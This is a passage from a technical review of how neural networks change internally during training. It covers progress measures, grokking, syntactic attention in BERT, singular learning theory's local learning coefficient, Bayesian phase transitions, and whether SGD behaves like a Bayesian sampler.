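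Kangaslahti and colleagues first tried this on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Some output digits depend on a carry. In 257 + 168, for example, the tens digit is 2 only because 7 + 8 carries a 1. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the carries. Only 51% of the examples in the best cluster involved a carry, compared with 97% when they used POLCA.

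That comparison favours POLCA because it takes the best cluster from up to 50 directions, while the ordinary loss gives only one set of clusters. An older method that follows individual parameters is a fairer comparison, since it also had 50 attempts. It reached 79%.

The total loss flattened after about 1,000 steps. About 36% of the POLCA clusters had their sharpest change, or breakthrough, after that point, compared with none of the clusters from ordinary loss curves. When the researchers replaced the chosen directions with random ones, the best carry cluster was still 90% pure, but the share of late breakthroughs fell to 3%. The late breakthroughs therefore depend heavily on which directions one examines. They also may not be jumps in performance, because movement in other directions can cancel a drop along one of them, and the test for a breakthrough picks out the sharpest bend in a curve,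 however slight.

A second experiment used a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster consisted mostly of predictions of "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The labels were based on parts of speech and refined by hand, so a cluster of examples that needed search would probably have gone unlabelled. POLCA also requires frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, and nobody has yet shown that it works on large models.

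### Grokking: the circuit forms before the jump

A progress measure uses a network's internals to calculate how far a mechanism has formed. The clearest example comes from grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 makes 7, using 30% of the possible pairs. It soon got those pairs right, but it failed on the others until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

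The researchers worked out how the finished network adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle and combines the angles for a and b into an angle for a + b. It then gives every possible answer c a score based on

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113.

The cosine is largest when c is the right answer. The network uses five values of k, called key frequencies, and adds up the results.

Knowing these frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could test the circuit at earlier checkpoints. They computed the restricted loss using only the parts of the output at the five frequencies, to measure how well the circuit works by itself. They computed the excluded loss on the training data after removing those frequencies from the output, to measure how well the network performs without the circuit.

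| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circuit grew gradually for thousands of epochs while the training and test losses stayed flat. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, probably drove this growth, because the circuit needs smaller weights than memorization does. The test loss dropped only when weight decay removed the memorized answers. A sudden gain in planning ability could likewise come long after the circuits for planning had formed.

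Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, studied the same kind of plateau in a network trained to add modulo 31. In each of 20 runs, the training loss varied by less than 8% between steps 4,500 and 12,000, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. They also fitted a new output layer to the network's features at successive checkpoints, using the training pairs. This refitted version reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network did.

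Refitting the output layer has the advantage of not requiring knowledge of how the finished circuit works. However, the training method was unusual in that each update, apart from weight decay, had a fixed length regardless of the gradient's size. The features may therefore have changed more on the plateau than they would under ordinary SGD.

### Syntactic attention before grammatical ability

Internal structure can also appear before the related ability in ordinary language training. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in missing words. During training, some attention heads specialize in grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object, a pattern the researchers call syntactic attention structure. They measured it by taking the best head for each relation and counting how often its strongest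 attention linked a word to the correct partner. They tested grammatical ability separately by checking whether the model gave the correct sentence a higher probability in pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself".

A single steep drop in the loss curve hid two changes. Syntactic attention rose abruptly near the start, and grammatical ability improved sharply later in the drop.

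To test whether the attention structure mattered, Chen and colleagues trained models with a penalty on attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, the penalized models scored 67% on the grammar test, compared with 74% for ordinary models and 50% for guessing. By 300,000 steps, the penalized models scored 62% and the ordinary models 75%. These averages support a causal role for syntactic attention, but they don't establish the paper's claim that it is necessary, and the penalty may have blocked other useful information. Rewarding syntactic attention left the grammar score at 74% and made the loss considerably worse.

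Across 25 finished BERT models, those with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar. A researcher with only the final checkpoints, without the training history, might have concluded that syntactic attention was irrelevant.

The penalized models also had transitions that their loss curve did not show. After an early drop, their loss declined gradually, while their ability to fill in a missing word improved in separate jumps, first for long passages and then for shorter ones.

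### Is sudden emergence an artefact of the metric?

Some apparent jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Barez and colleagues summarize Schaeffer and others' (2023) argument that reported emergent abilities are artefacts of discontinuous metrics. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, its score is p¹⁰. Steady improvement in p can then look like a jump in the score, which goes from 0.001 to 0.11, 0.35 and 0.90 as p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99.

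Discontinuous metrics explain some sharp changes, but sharp changes also appear in continuous metrics. Chen and colleagues replaced their attention score with the amount of attention on the correct word, and their grammar score with the relative probability of the correct sentence. Both new measures still changed abruptly. The original measures also changed abruptly when the researchers plotted them against how far the parameters had moved instead of the number of steps, so unusually large updates were not the cause.

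*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for generated text. In all five runs, the average length of correct words jumped from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters around steps 230 to 250. The in-context learning score is continuous too, since it is a difference between two losses.

Even when a continuous metric jumps, the mechanism behind it may have formed gradually. In grokking, the test loss drops sharply after the circuit has been growing for thousands of epochs. Barez and colleagues mention experiments in which many attention heads gradually became more induction-like, and only their combined effect on behaviour was abrupt. Researchers have to measure the mechanism itself to find out whether a structural transition took place.

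### Most progress measures need a known mechanism

Nanda and colleagues could calculate the restricted loss only because they had found the five key frequencies in the finished network. Measures of induction heads and syntactic attention also depend on a prior description of what the heads do. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all demonstrations of early internal warning signs are retrospective, because researchers analyze the completed mechanism and then go back through the checkpoints. Even after they understood the mechanism, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

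Once researchers know a mechanism, they can look for it in new runs, as Olsson and colleagues did for induction heads across dozens of models. To build a progress measure for internal search, researchers would need to understand at least one searching network well, and the measure could still miss a network that searched differently. POLCA, local learning coefficient (LLC) curves and crosscoders can find changes without a known mechanism, but researchers still have to work out whether those changes involve search.

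## How does singular learning theory describe a change of solution?

The local learning coefficient (LLC) comes from singular learning theory (SLT), which Sumio Watanabe developed. In SLT, a change of solution is a Bayesian phase transition, in which probability shifts from one region of parameter settings to another as the amount of data grows.

### Prior, posterior and free energy

The prior is the probability of each parameter setting before any data are observed, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. A setting's posterior is its prior multiplied by the probability that the setting gives to the observed data, divided by the sum of these products over all settings so that the posteriors add up to 1.

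Suppose a model has 1,000 possible settings, each with a prior of 0.001. In one group of 100 settings, each setting gives probability 0.5 to every example we observe. One other setting fits better and gives probability 0.6. The remaining 899 fit so badly that we can ignore them. After n examples, the group has a total weight of 0.1 × 0.5ⁿ and the single setting has 0.001 × 0.6ⁿ.

The group starts ahead because it is larger, but each new example multiplies the odds by 1.2 in favour of the single setting, which fits better. After 10 examples, the group is still 16 times as probable as the single setting. The two are about equally probable after 25, and after 50 the single setting is 91 times as probable as the group.

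The free energy of a region is minus the natural logarithm of its weight. For the group it is 0.693n + 2.3, and for the single setting it is 0.511n + 6.9. The numbers multiplying n are the losses per example (−ln 0.5 and −ln 0.6), and the constants are larger for smaller regions. The region with the lower free energy has the higher posterior probability, and a difference of k gives odds of eᵏ to 1 in its favor.

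The name comes from physics. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, Watanabe (2024) treats the total loss as the counterpart of energy and the posterior as the counterpart of a physical system's equilibrium state.

### What makes a model singular

In a real network the parameters are continuous, so the size of a region is a volume instead of a count. Many settings can also compute the same function. For example, in the two-parameter network with output abx, the settings (a, b) = (1, 4), (2, 2) and (8, 0.5) all multiply the input by 4. If 4 is the correct multiplier, the best settings form the curve ab = 4.

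*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls a model regular if different parameter settings always give different predictions and every small change to the parameters alters the predictions at a rate above zero. Formally, the second condition requires the Fisher information matrix, which measures this sensitivity, to be positive definite everywhere. A model that fails either condition is singular, and neural networks generally fail both.

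In a regular model, the Bayesian posterior settles into a bell curve around the single best parameter setting and narrows smoothly as data accumulate, as Lee, Smith and colleagues explain in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025). In a singular model, the posterior can concentrate in one region and later jump to another, because some solutions occupy much more volume than others.

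### Measuring a solution by its volume

For a solution at a local minimum of the loss, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of that minimum. The LLC, written λ, describes how fast V(ε) shrinks as ε decreases.

Two networks, each with a single parameter w, show the difference. One outputs wx and the other w²x, and the correct output is always zero. If x² averages 1, their mean squared errors are w² and w⁴. Both have their minimum at w = 0, but w⁴ is much flatter near that point.

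| Tolerance ε | Width of the region where w² < ε | Width of the region where w⁴ < ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

The widths are 2ε^(1/2) and 2ε^(1/4). The exponents are the LLCs, so λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. In general, for small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−ln ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, called the multiplicity, is a positive whole number. When m = 1, the logarithm disappears and the volume is simply proportional to ε^λ. A case with m = 2 is the loss a²b², which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, uses as an example. Its best settings are the two axes, which cross at the origin. Here λ is 1/2, although a regular model with two parameters would have λ = 1.

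Lau and colleagues show that the LLC, λ, is also approximately the number of extra bits needed to specify the region when an already small tolerance is halved. A solution with a lower λ therefore needs less precise parameters, and SLT calls it simpler in this sense.

In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet, a mathematician who works on SLT, explains that in the simplest cases, where the loss near a solution is a sum of k independent squares, λ = k/2. For example, a model with ten parameters whose loss uses only eight squares has λ = 4, because the parameters can move in two directions without changing the loss. A regular model with d parameters has no such directions, so λ = d/2 everywhere.

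Stretching the parameter axes changes c but not λ. Lau and colleagues prove that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates that preserves the loss, whereas many measures based on curvature can change. But the definition requires a local minimum. Levine notes that at a saddle point some nearby settings have lower loss, so the volume does not shrink to zero.

### The free energy formula

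The LLC enters the free energy because more data make the posterior less tolerant of small errors. After n examples, a setting whose average loss is ε above the minimum has its weight reduced by a factor of about e^(−nε). This reduction is mild until ε reaches about 1/n. The region's weight is therefore roughly e^(−nL), where L is the lowest loss in the region, multiplied by the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking minus the logarithm gives

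F ≈ nL + λ ln n + lower-order terms.

nL measures how badly the region's best setting fits the data, and λ ln n is the penalty for complexity. The lower-order terms are −(m − 1) ln ln n and a remainder that stays bounded as n grows. Watanabe proved the formula under technical conditions on the loss. According to Lau and colleagues, one key condition holds automatically if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, but it is unclear how reasonable the conditions are for real data.

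The logarithm can also be derived by adding up prediction losses. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) shows that each new example raises the average free energy by the expected loss from predicting that example using all the earlier ones. If this loss is about L + λ/k at the k-th example, the total after n examples is about nL + λ ln n. A complex solution has a larger λ because its predictions have higher loss while its parameters are still uncertain.

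### When the better solution takes over

Suppose region A has a simple solution with a high loss, and region B has a more complex solution with a lower loss. Write ΔL for the amount by which B's loss is lower and Δλ for the amount by which its LLC is higher. Ignoring the lower-order terms, the two free energies are equal when

nΔL = Δλ ln n, or n/ln n = Δλ/ΔL.

The solution of this equation is the critical sample size. A has the higher posterior probability until n reaches this size, because B's complexity penalty outweighs its better fit. B then becomes more probable because nΔL grows in proportion to n, while the penalty grows only logarithmically. Since n/ln n increases for n above 3, this change can happen only once in that range. If B had both the lower loss and the lower LLC, it would be more probable at every n, and there would be no transition.

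*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) calls the competing regions internal models because they all belong to the same network architecture.

### Pentagons and hexagons

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested the theory on a network small enough for them to calculate the LLCs. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. Their network has six inputs, compresses them into two numbers and tries to reconstruct all six. Only one input is active at a time, with a random value between 0 and 1. The output is

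f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each column of the matrix W corresponds to one input and can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. The vector b contains one bias (an added constant) per output. Arrows that point in similar directions interfere, and negative biases remove some of the unwanted output. At many of the network's critical points, where the gradient is zero, the arrows form regular polygons.

In the pentagon solution, five arrows point to the corners of a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. The average squared error is 0.06874 in total, of which 0.056 (1/18) comes from ignoring that input. The hexagon solution represents all six inputs. Its arrows are more crowded, so the error on each of the five inputs that the pentagon also represents is about three times as large, but the total falls to 0.04819.

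Here, each LLC (λ) is half the number of independent parameter directions that change the loss. The network has 18 parameters, twelve arrow coordinates and six biases. Rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged, so the hexagon has 17 such directions and λ = 17/2 = 8.5. In the pentagon, the unused arrow's two coordinates and its bias can also vary within limits without changing the loss, which leaves 14 directions and λ = 7.

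The hexagon therefore has a lower loss, by ΔL = 0.02055, but is more complex, by Δλ = 1.5. The ratio Δλ/ΔL is about 73, and solving n/ln n = 73 gives a critical sample size of about 445.

Chen and colleagues themselves predict 601 because they add a constant for the prior, which is a bell curve centred on zero for every parameter. The hexagon has longer arrows and larger biases than the pentagon, so it is less probable under this prior, which adds 2.75 to its free energy relative to the pentagon's. With this term, the formula gives the following odds.

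| Examples | Hexagon's advantage in fit | Complexity penalty | Prior penalty | More probable solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.1 | 7.9 | 2.8 | Pentagon, about 730 to 1 |
| 400 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 2.8 | Pentagon, about 34 to 1 |
| 600 | 12.3 | 9.6 | 2.8 | Roughly even |
| 800 | 16.4 | 10.0 | 2.8 | Hexagon, about 39 to 1 |
| 1,000 | 20.6 | 10.4 | 2.8 | Hexagon, about 1,700 to 1 |

The loss and LLC of each polygon stay fixed throughout the table. The odds reverse within a few hundred examples because a steady change in free energy changes the odds exponentially.

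To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk designed to visit parameter settings in proportion to their probability. They used ten datasets of each size and classified every sample by the shape of its arrows and the number of positive biases. Hexagons became more common than pentagons between 600 and 700 examples. Below about 400 examples, the classification became uncertain and the formula less trustworthy, so they drew no firm conclusions.

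### A missing factor of one half

The close match between 601 and the sampled range depends on how the loss is scaled. In the free energy formula, L must be the negative log of the probability the model gives an example, apart from constants that are the same for every setting. Chen and colleagues define that probability as proportional to exp(−½‖x − f(x)‖²), which makes L half the squared error. But the losses in their table, and the prediction based on them, use the full squared error.

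Halving the losses reduces ΔL to 0.010275, doubles Δλ/ΔL to about 146, and raises the critical sample size to about 1,010 without the prior term or 1,317 with it. Each example provides half as much evidence for the hexagon, so it takes roughly twice as many examples to outweigh the added complexity.

The paper's appendix describes the sampling with the halved version. If the sampling code followed that description, the transition came at about half the predicted number of examples. If the code left out the half, as the prediction does, the predicted and observed transitions agree very well. The paper does not make clear which version the code used, so one should be careful about citing the match as a precise test of the formula. The experiment is still good evidence that the posterior moves from pentagons to hexagons as data accumulate.

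*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) treats this work as verifying the theory for Bayesian learning in small models.

### What the prior and the other constants change

The formula is exact only as n goes to infinity, but a transition happens at a finite n, so terms that do not grow with n can shift the predicted transition considerably. In the pentagon-to-hexagon case, the prior term delays it from n = 445 to n = 601. For an earlier transition, from a type of square to the pentagon, Chen and colleagues calculate a delay from 327 to 380.

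They assume that the prior supplies most of the constant term, but acknowledge that such terms are not well understood. The constant also depends on how steeply the loss rises around each solution and how much room there is along its free directions. Nobody knows these constants for each region of a large network's parameter space, so the formula can explain why transitions occur but can't predict the sample size at which to expect one.

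A prior whose density is zero at a solution can change λ there, while a prior that is positive at the solution affects only the constants. For the loss w⁴, λ is 1/4 under a uniform prior. If the prior density is instead proportional to |w|, the prior probability of the region |w| < ε^(1/4) is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2.

Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice in statistics, gives more weight to parameter settings where the predictions are sensitive to the parameters. Watanabe notes that it is zero at singularities, so λ is at least d/2 in a singular model. The Bayesian preference for solutions with many free directions therefore depends on the prior being nonzero at those solutions.

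### Equal loss does not mean equal structure

When two regions have the same loss, the nL terms cancel and the odds between the regions depend on the lower-order terms. For example, a network that solves loop-free mazes by blocking dead ends might have exactly the same loss as one that searches. If the searcher's λ were higher by 2, the odds in favour of the dead-end blocker would grow in proportion to n², so ten times as much data would multiply them by 100.

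Lee and colleagues call transitions of this kind Type B. The loss stays the same and the LLC decreases, while the lower-order terms increase. For example, suppose the simpler solution's λ is lower by 1 and its constant term is higher by 7. The more complex solution is more probable until ln n reaches 7, at about 1,100 examples, after which the simpler one is. In Type A transitions, like the one from pentagon to hexagon, the loss falls and the LLC rises.

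A test set drawn from the training distribution cannot distinguish two mechanisms that agree on that distribution. Levine points out that they may still behave differently on other inputs. The dead-end blocker and the searcher, for instance, could behave differently on mazes with loops. Levine also notes that the theory does not guarantee that the more probable mechanism is the one the designers intended.

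### What the LLC does not measure

The local learning coefficient (LLC) measures how much the parameters can vary before the loss rises on a particular data distribution. It does not measure search, goals or what a representation contains. Two solutions can have the same LLC but work differently.

In the toy model, the hexagon and a variant of the pentagon are such a pair. In the variant, the sixth arrow has length zero and its bias is fixed at 1/12, so the network outputs a constant guess for the sixth input. Both solutions have λ = 8.5, so the LLC alone cannot distinguish them, although the variant represents five inputs and the hexagon represents six. The variant's loss is 0.06180, so it becomes more probable than the ordinary pentagon only at about 1,600 examples, when the hexagon already has almost all the probability.

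A low LLC does not mean that a short program could do the same job, either. Lau and colleagues construct a model with one parameter w between 0 and 1:

f(x, w) = w⁸f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)f₂(x).

Here f₁ returns its input, and f₂ is a random lookup table. Near w = 0, where the model computes the lookup table, the squared error grows like w¹⁶, so λ = 1/16. Near w = 1, where it returns its input, the error grows like (1 − w)², so λ = 1/2. The lookup table is much harder to describe but has the lower LLC, because this model can implement it with a far less precise value of w.

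Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived. They suspect that parameters in real networks act more like source code, in which case the LLC might track the complexity of the algorithm more closely, but they have not proved this. Until someone does, the argument that search is a compact solution does not imply that a searching network has a low LLC.

A sudden change in the LLC can still be useful evidence. Murfet argues that it may indicate a qualitative change in the posterior. When researchers cannot calculate the LLC, they can estimate it by sampling parameter values near a checkpoint.

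## Do Bayesian phase transitions carry over to training by gradient descent?

A Bayesian phase transition happens as the amount of data grows, whereas a training run usually uses a fixed dataset. Chen and colleagues, who calculated the pentagon-to-hexagon transition, proposed a link between Bayesian transitions and those in training, which they call the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: "The dynamical transitions α → β encountered in neural network training have Bayesian antecedents."

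α and β are regions of parameter space, each around a critical point such as the pentagon. A run makes the dynamical transition α → β if it comes near α's critical point and later near β's, without meeting another critical point in between. The transition has a Bayesian antecedent if β overtakes α in posterior probability at some number of examples. That number can differ from the size of the training set, and β need not ever be the most probable region.

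The hypothesis could be false. If β has a lower loss, a lower local learning coefficient (LLC) and a smaller constant term than α, there is no Bayesian transition from α to β, but SGD could still move from one to the other.

### Whole regions and single paths

The posterior weighs all regions at once, however far apart they are, whereas SGD takes small steps from one starting point and can get stuck. Suppose that a simple solution and a better but more complex one lie in separate valleys, and that every path between them climbs at least 0.1 above the loss of the simple one. The posterior weights each setting by e^(−nL), where n is the number of examples and L is the loss. The density on top of the ridge, relative to the floor of the first valley, is then at most about 1/22,000 with 100 examples and about 10^(−44) with 1,000. More data therefore moves the posterior towards the better solution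 while making the ridge harder to cross in small steps.

Chen and colleagues write that there is no necessary relation between Bayesian phase transitions and transitions during SGD training. The two processes share a set of critical points. The posterior concentrates around some of them, and SGD slows down near them because the gradient is small. This is a good reason to expect the same solutions in both settings, but not the same transitions between them.

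### Opposing staircases in the toy model

To look for a link, Chen and colleagues trained their six-input toy model on 1,000 examples. They started each run from a four-arrow solution with a little random noise added, and estimated the LLC every 30 epochs. When a run made a transition, the loss dropped from one plateau to the next and the estimated LLC jumped. They call this pattern "opposing staircases".

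Their appendix shows all seven runs, from 30 random seeds, that had a transition. The estimated LLC rose at all nine transitions in these runs. The other runs had no transition, so they aren't evidence either way. In a second experiment, the researchers started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at 100 examples. These runs also had plateaus at the known critical points, and the plateaus with lower loss generally had higher LLCs.

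The paper lists eight transitions between critical points. Free energy curves suggest a Bayesian antecedent for six of them. The evidence for the other two is inconclusive because their antecedents would occur at very small sample sizes, where a slight error in the LLC or the constant term could remove them.

The theory also predicts that each later transition reduces the loss by less per unit of added complexity, because a Bayesian transition happens when n/ln n equals Δλ/ΔL, ignoring constant terms. The observed sequences fit this. Going from one type of square to the pentagon lowers the loss by 0.035 and raises the LLC by about 2, a reduction of 0.018 per unit. The next step, to the pentagon variant that outputs a constant guess for the sixth input, lowers the loss by 0.007 and raises the LLC by 1.5, a reduction of only 0.005 per unit.

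These results support the hypothesis less strongly than the clean count suggests. Both experiments started from solutions that tend to be simple and have a high loss. A run that reduces its loss from there will usually reach a more complex solution, whether or not the posterior plays a role. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics predicts the same staircases, since a linear network that learns one mode at a time also becomes more complex as its loss falls. Some LLC estimates were also negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. Chen and colleagues attribute this to sampler settings that do not suit highly degenerate points, and argue that the ranking of the estimates is still correct.

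The training runs also departed from what the posterior favours at their sample size. With 1,000 examples, hexagons already outnumbered pentagons in the posterior samples, but none of the eight transitions leads to a hexagon. Some runs went from the pentagon to its variant instead. The formula gives this move a Bayesian antecedent at a larger sample size, but with 1,000 examples it still makes the pentagon about 30 times as probable as the variant, so the posterior favours the opposite move.

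### A Bayesian theory of copy heads

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, tested a different link, between the posterior and where training ends. They studied copy heads, which are attention heads that attend to the previous token and form the first half of an induction head. Their network has one attention layer and must output the previous token at each position of a random sequence.

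The researchers averaged over the network's weights to obtain a posterior over attention patterns. They then described each pattern by two numbers:

G = c₁U + c₂C.

U is uniform attention to all positions, C is attention to the previous position only, and c₁ and c₂ measure how much of each the attention pattern contains. The prior gives the copy pattern low probability, but the pattern's likelihood advantage grows with the number of training sequences.

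With softmax, the nonlinear step in standard attention, the most probable attention pattern jumps from nearly uniform to copying at about 300 training sequences, which is a first-order transition. Without softmax, the network first begins to use uniform attention in a second-order transition, where c₁ grows continuously from zero. Copying then develops gradually as the amount of data increases.

Lavie and colleagues compared these predictions with networks trained by Adam and with a Langevin sampler, which adds random noise to gradient steps to eventually sample the posterior. Both closely matched the theory. For softmax attention, every Adam run reached the solution that is most probable under the theory. For linear attention, some runs got stuck in less probable ones, which the reported results exclude. The match therefore shows that Adam can find the most probable solution in this task,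 though not that it always does.

Each point in the comparison is a separate network, trained to the end on a fixed number of sequences. The experiment therefore does not test the antecedent hypothesis, which concerns transitions within a run. This also limits the paper's warning that a first-order transition gives no advance signal and may be impossible to anticipate by monitoring, because the jump is between the final states of networks trained on different amounts of data. Within one run, the weights move in small steps, so closely spaced checkpoints might still show copying as it forms.

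### Grokking as a choice between basins

In grokking, the dataset stays fixed and the training loss is already near zero when the network begins to generalize. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) therefore attributes the timing of the network's move between competing solutions, or basins, to the optimizer, and does not treat training time as a substitute for sample size. It uses the LLC separately, to rank the basins by how much posterior probability they should have.

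Two-layer networks whose neurons square their inputs were trained to add numbers modulo a prime. In 100 runs with modulus 53, the average local learning coefficient (LLC), estimated from training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell. During the fall, training accuracy hardly changed, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose sharply. This fits a move from a complex memorizing solution to a simpler general one. A standard measure of the loss surface's average curvature followed the LLC closely until grokking ended, so it would also have revealed the change.

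The paper also derives formulas for the LLC, but they do not establish that it is lower for generalizing than for memorizing, so the evidence that the LLC falls is experimental. For the network in the experiment, which has 1,024 hidden neurons, the formulas give at most 27,136 for memorizing and at most 80,896 for generalizing, the reverse of the claimed order. The two numbers are not comparable, because the memorizing formula keeps the first layer fixed and counts only changes to the second. The generalizing formula also assumes that no neurons are redundant, and a solution with redundant neurons would have a lower LLC.

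Grokking does not follow the opposing staircases, because the LLC falls while the training loss stays almost level. Any Bayesian antecedent would therefore be a Type B transition, whose existence depends on the constant terms and can't be determined without them. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that a full theoretical connection between the posterior and SGD is still missing.

### Does SGD behave like a Langevin sampler?

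If SGD sampled from the posterior, Bayesian phase transitions would be much easier to connect to transitions during training. *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler?* gives this idea some support. It found a strong correlation, across a range of architectures and datasets, between the probability that SGD arrives at a given function and the function's posterior probability. But it compared the results of training and did not examine the intermediate stages.

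Langevin dynamics provides a possible mechanism. It moves the parameters down the gradient and adds random noise:

dθ = −∇L dt + √(2/n) dB.

Here dB is a small random step, equally likely in every direction. If the process runs long enough, the probability of finding it at a setting becomes proportional to e^(−nL), which is the posterior under a uniform prior. This depends on the noise being isotropic (equally strong in all directions) and having the same strength at every setting.

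SGD's noise has neither property. It comes from the difference between the gradient on a small batch and the gradient on all the data. Corlouer and colleagues calculated this difference for deep linear networks and found that it is anisotropic (stronger in some directions than in others) and state-dependent (changing as the parameters move). Suppose that a two-layer network has learned an amount w of a mode of strength s. If the training labels contain no errors, the strength of the noise along that mode, which the paper calls its diffusion, is

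D(w) = 8(η/b)(s − w)²w²,

where η is the step size and b the number of examples in a batch. The diffusion is zero when w = 0, peaks at w = s/2 and returns to zero when the network has fully learned the mode. With s = 4, the diffusion at w = 0.001 is only about a millionth of its peak.

Corlouer and colleagues suggest using the peak in the noise to predict when the network will finish learning a mode, but the peak gives only a short warning. In the logistic equation, the mode grows at a rate of 2(s − w)w, and D is proportional to the square of this rate. The noise therefore peaks exactly when the mode is growing fastest, which is halfway through the transition.

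The noise also affects where training settles. Without label errors, the stationary distribution, which describes the process after a very long time, is a point mass at w = s, where gradient descent without noise would also end. With random label errors, some noise remains at w = s, and the stationary distribution is roughly a Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially as the loss rises. Its variance is proportional to η/b. Corlouer and colleagues suspect that even this distribution would eventually collapse to a point.

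In the experiments with correct labels, SGD ended much closer to a single value than a simulation with isotropic noise did. The calculation assumes very small steps, fresh Gaussian data, balanced layers and modes that do not mix, although its qualitative predictions also held when the last two conditions were not fully met. This is fairly strong evidence that isotropic Langevin noise is a poor model of SGD in linear networks, and gives no reason to expect a better match in nonlinear ones.

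SGD differs from Bayesian learning in other ways too. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, by Corlouer and Nicolas Mace, used small artificial loss surfaces to test whether SGD ends up distributed like a Bayesian posterior. Corlouer and colleagues cite it as showing that SGD can get stuck along a flat direction where a Bayesian learner would not. They also cite Wang and Jacot's work on linear networks with weight decay, in which SGD noise can cause jumps from higher-rank to lower-rank solutions but not back. Langevin noise, by contrast, allows jumps in both directions.

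### Drift among solutions with zero loss

Even if SGD were a Langevin process, one would still have to explain how it finds simpler solutions once the loss is zero. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, gives a partial answer. A special case of one of his examples has two parameters and the loss

L = x⁴y².

The loss is zero on the lines y = 0 and x = 0. Away from the point where they cross, the LLC is 1/2 on the line y = 0 and 1/4 on the line x = 0, the same values as for the losses w² and w⁴, respectively.

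Suppose the process starts on the line y = 0, at some distance x from the crossing. The gradient is zero all along this line, but the noise keeps pushing y slightly off it. The valley around the line widens as x shrinks, so the gradient off the line pushes the process towards the wider part. The average drift is −2/x, so the pull is 2 at a distance of 1 and 20 at a distance of 0.1. The process eventually reaches the line x = 0 and stays there, moving back and forth along it. It has gone from an LLC of 1/2 to one of 1/4 with no lasting change in loss.

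Larsson generalizes this to any nonnegative analytic loss, meaning one given by a power series near every point. He divides the zero-loss set into pieces, each with a single LLC and multiplicity. As the learning rate approaches zero, the mathematical description of the motion on each piece converges to a limit. Within the region studied, the limiting motion can leave a piece only for a more singular one, which has either a lower LLC or the same LLC and a higher multiplicity. Larsson does not prove that the original process converges to this limit, or that the motions on successive pieces join into a single process.

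The result offers an explanation for the falling LLC in grokking, but not for the staircases, where the loss changes. It also concerns small learning rates on a fixed dataset rather than a growing number of examples, and Larsson leaves the connection between the two open. In ordinary SGD, if a network fits every example with exactly zero loss, the gradient on each example is zero, so there is no batch noise to drive the drift. Label errors or a small remaining loss could supply some noise, but generally not the isotropic noise that Larsson assumes.

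### The "almost Bayesian" model

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, keep the link to the posterior but change the model of the motion. In ordinary Brownian motion, the typical distance from the start grows like the square root of time, so going twice as far takes four times as long. Late in training, they found that the weights often spread more slowly than this. They compare SGD to a particle moving through a porous material, where the shape of the pores limits which places it can reach. In their model, distance grows like t^(1/d), with

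d = 2λ/dₛ.

Here λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and dₛ describes how quickly SGD reaches new volume. If d is 4, going twice as far takes 16 times as long.

Within a region where the diffusion coefficient D is constant, the model's steady state is proportional to e^(−L/D). With a uniform prior, this is the posterior raised to the power 1/(nD), called a tempered posterior. For example, if n is 1,000 and D is 0.01, the power is 0.1, and posterior odds of 1,000 to 1 between two settings become about 2 to 1. D depends on the LLC, so how far SGD departs from the posterior depends on how easily it can move locally.

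The derivation assumes large batches and treats the late-stage noise as equally strong in all directions. It also assumes that the LLC is constant within the region, which Hennick and De Baerdemacker say tends to be true away from phase transitions. The model may therefore describe SGD between transitions, but it does not give the probability or timing of a move from one region to another.

### Does either kind of transition require the other?

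The claims about this link have very different standing.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
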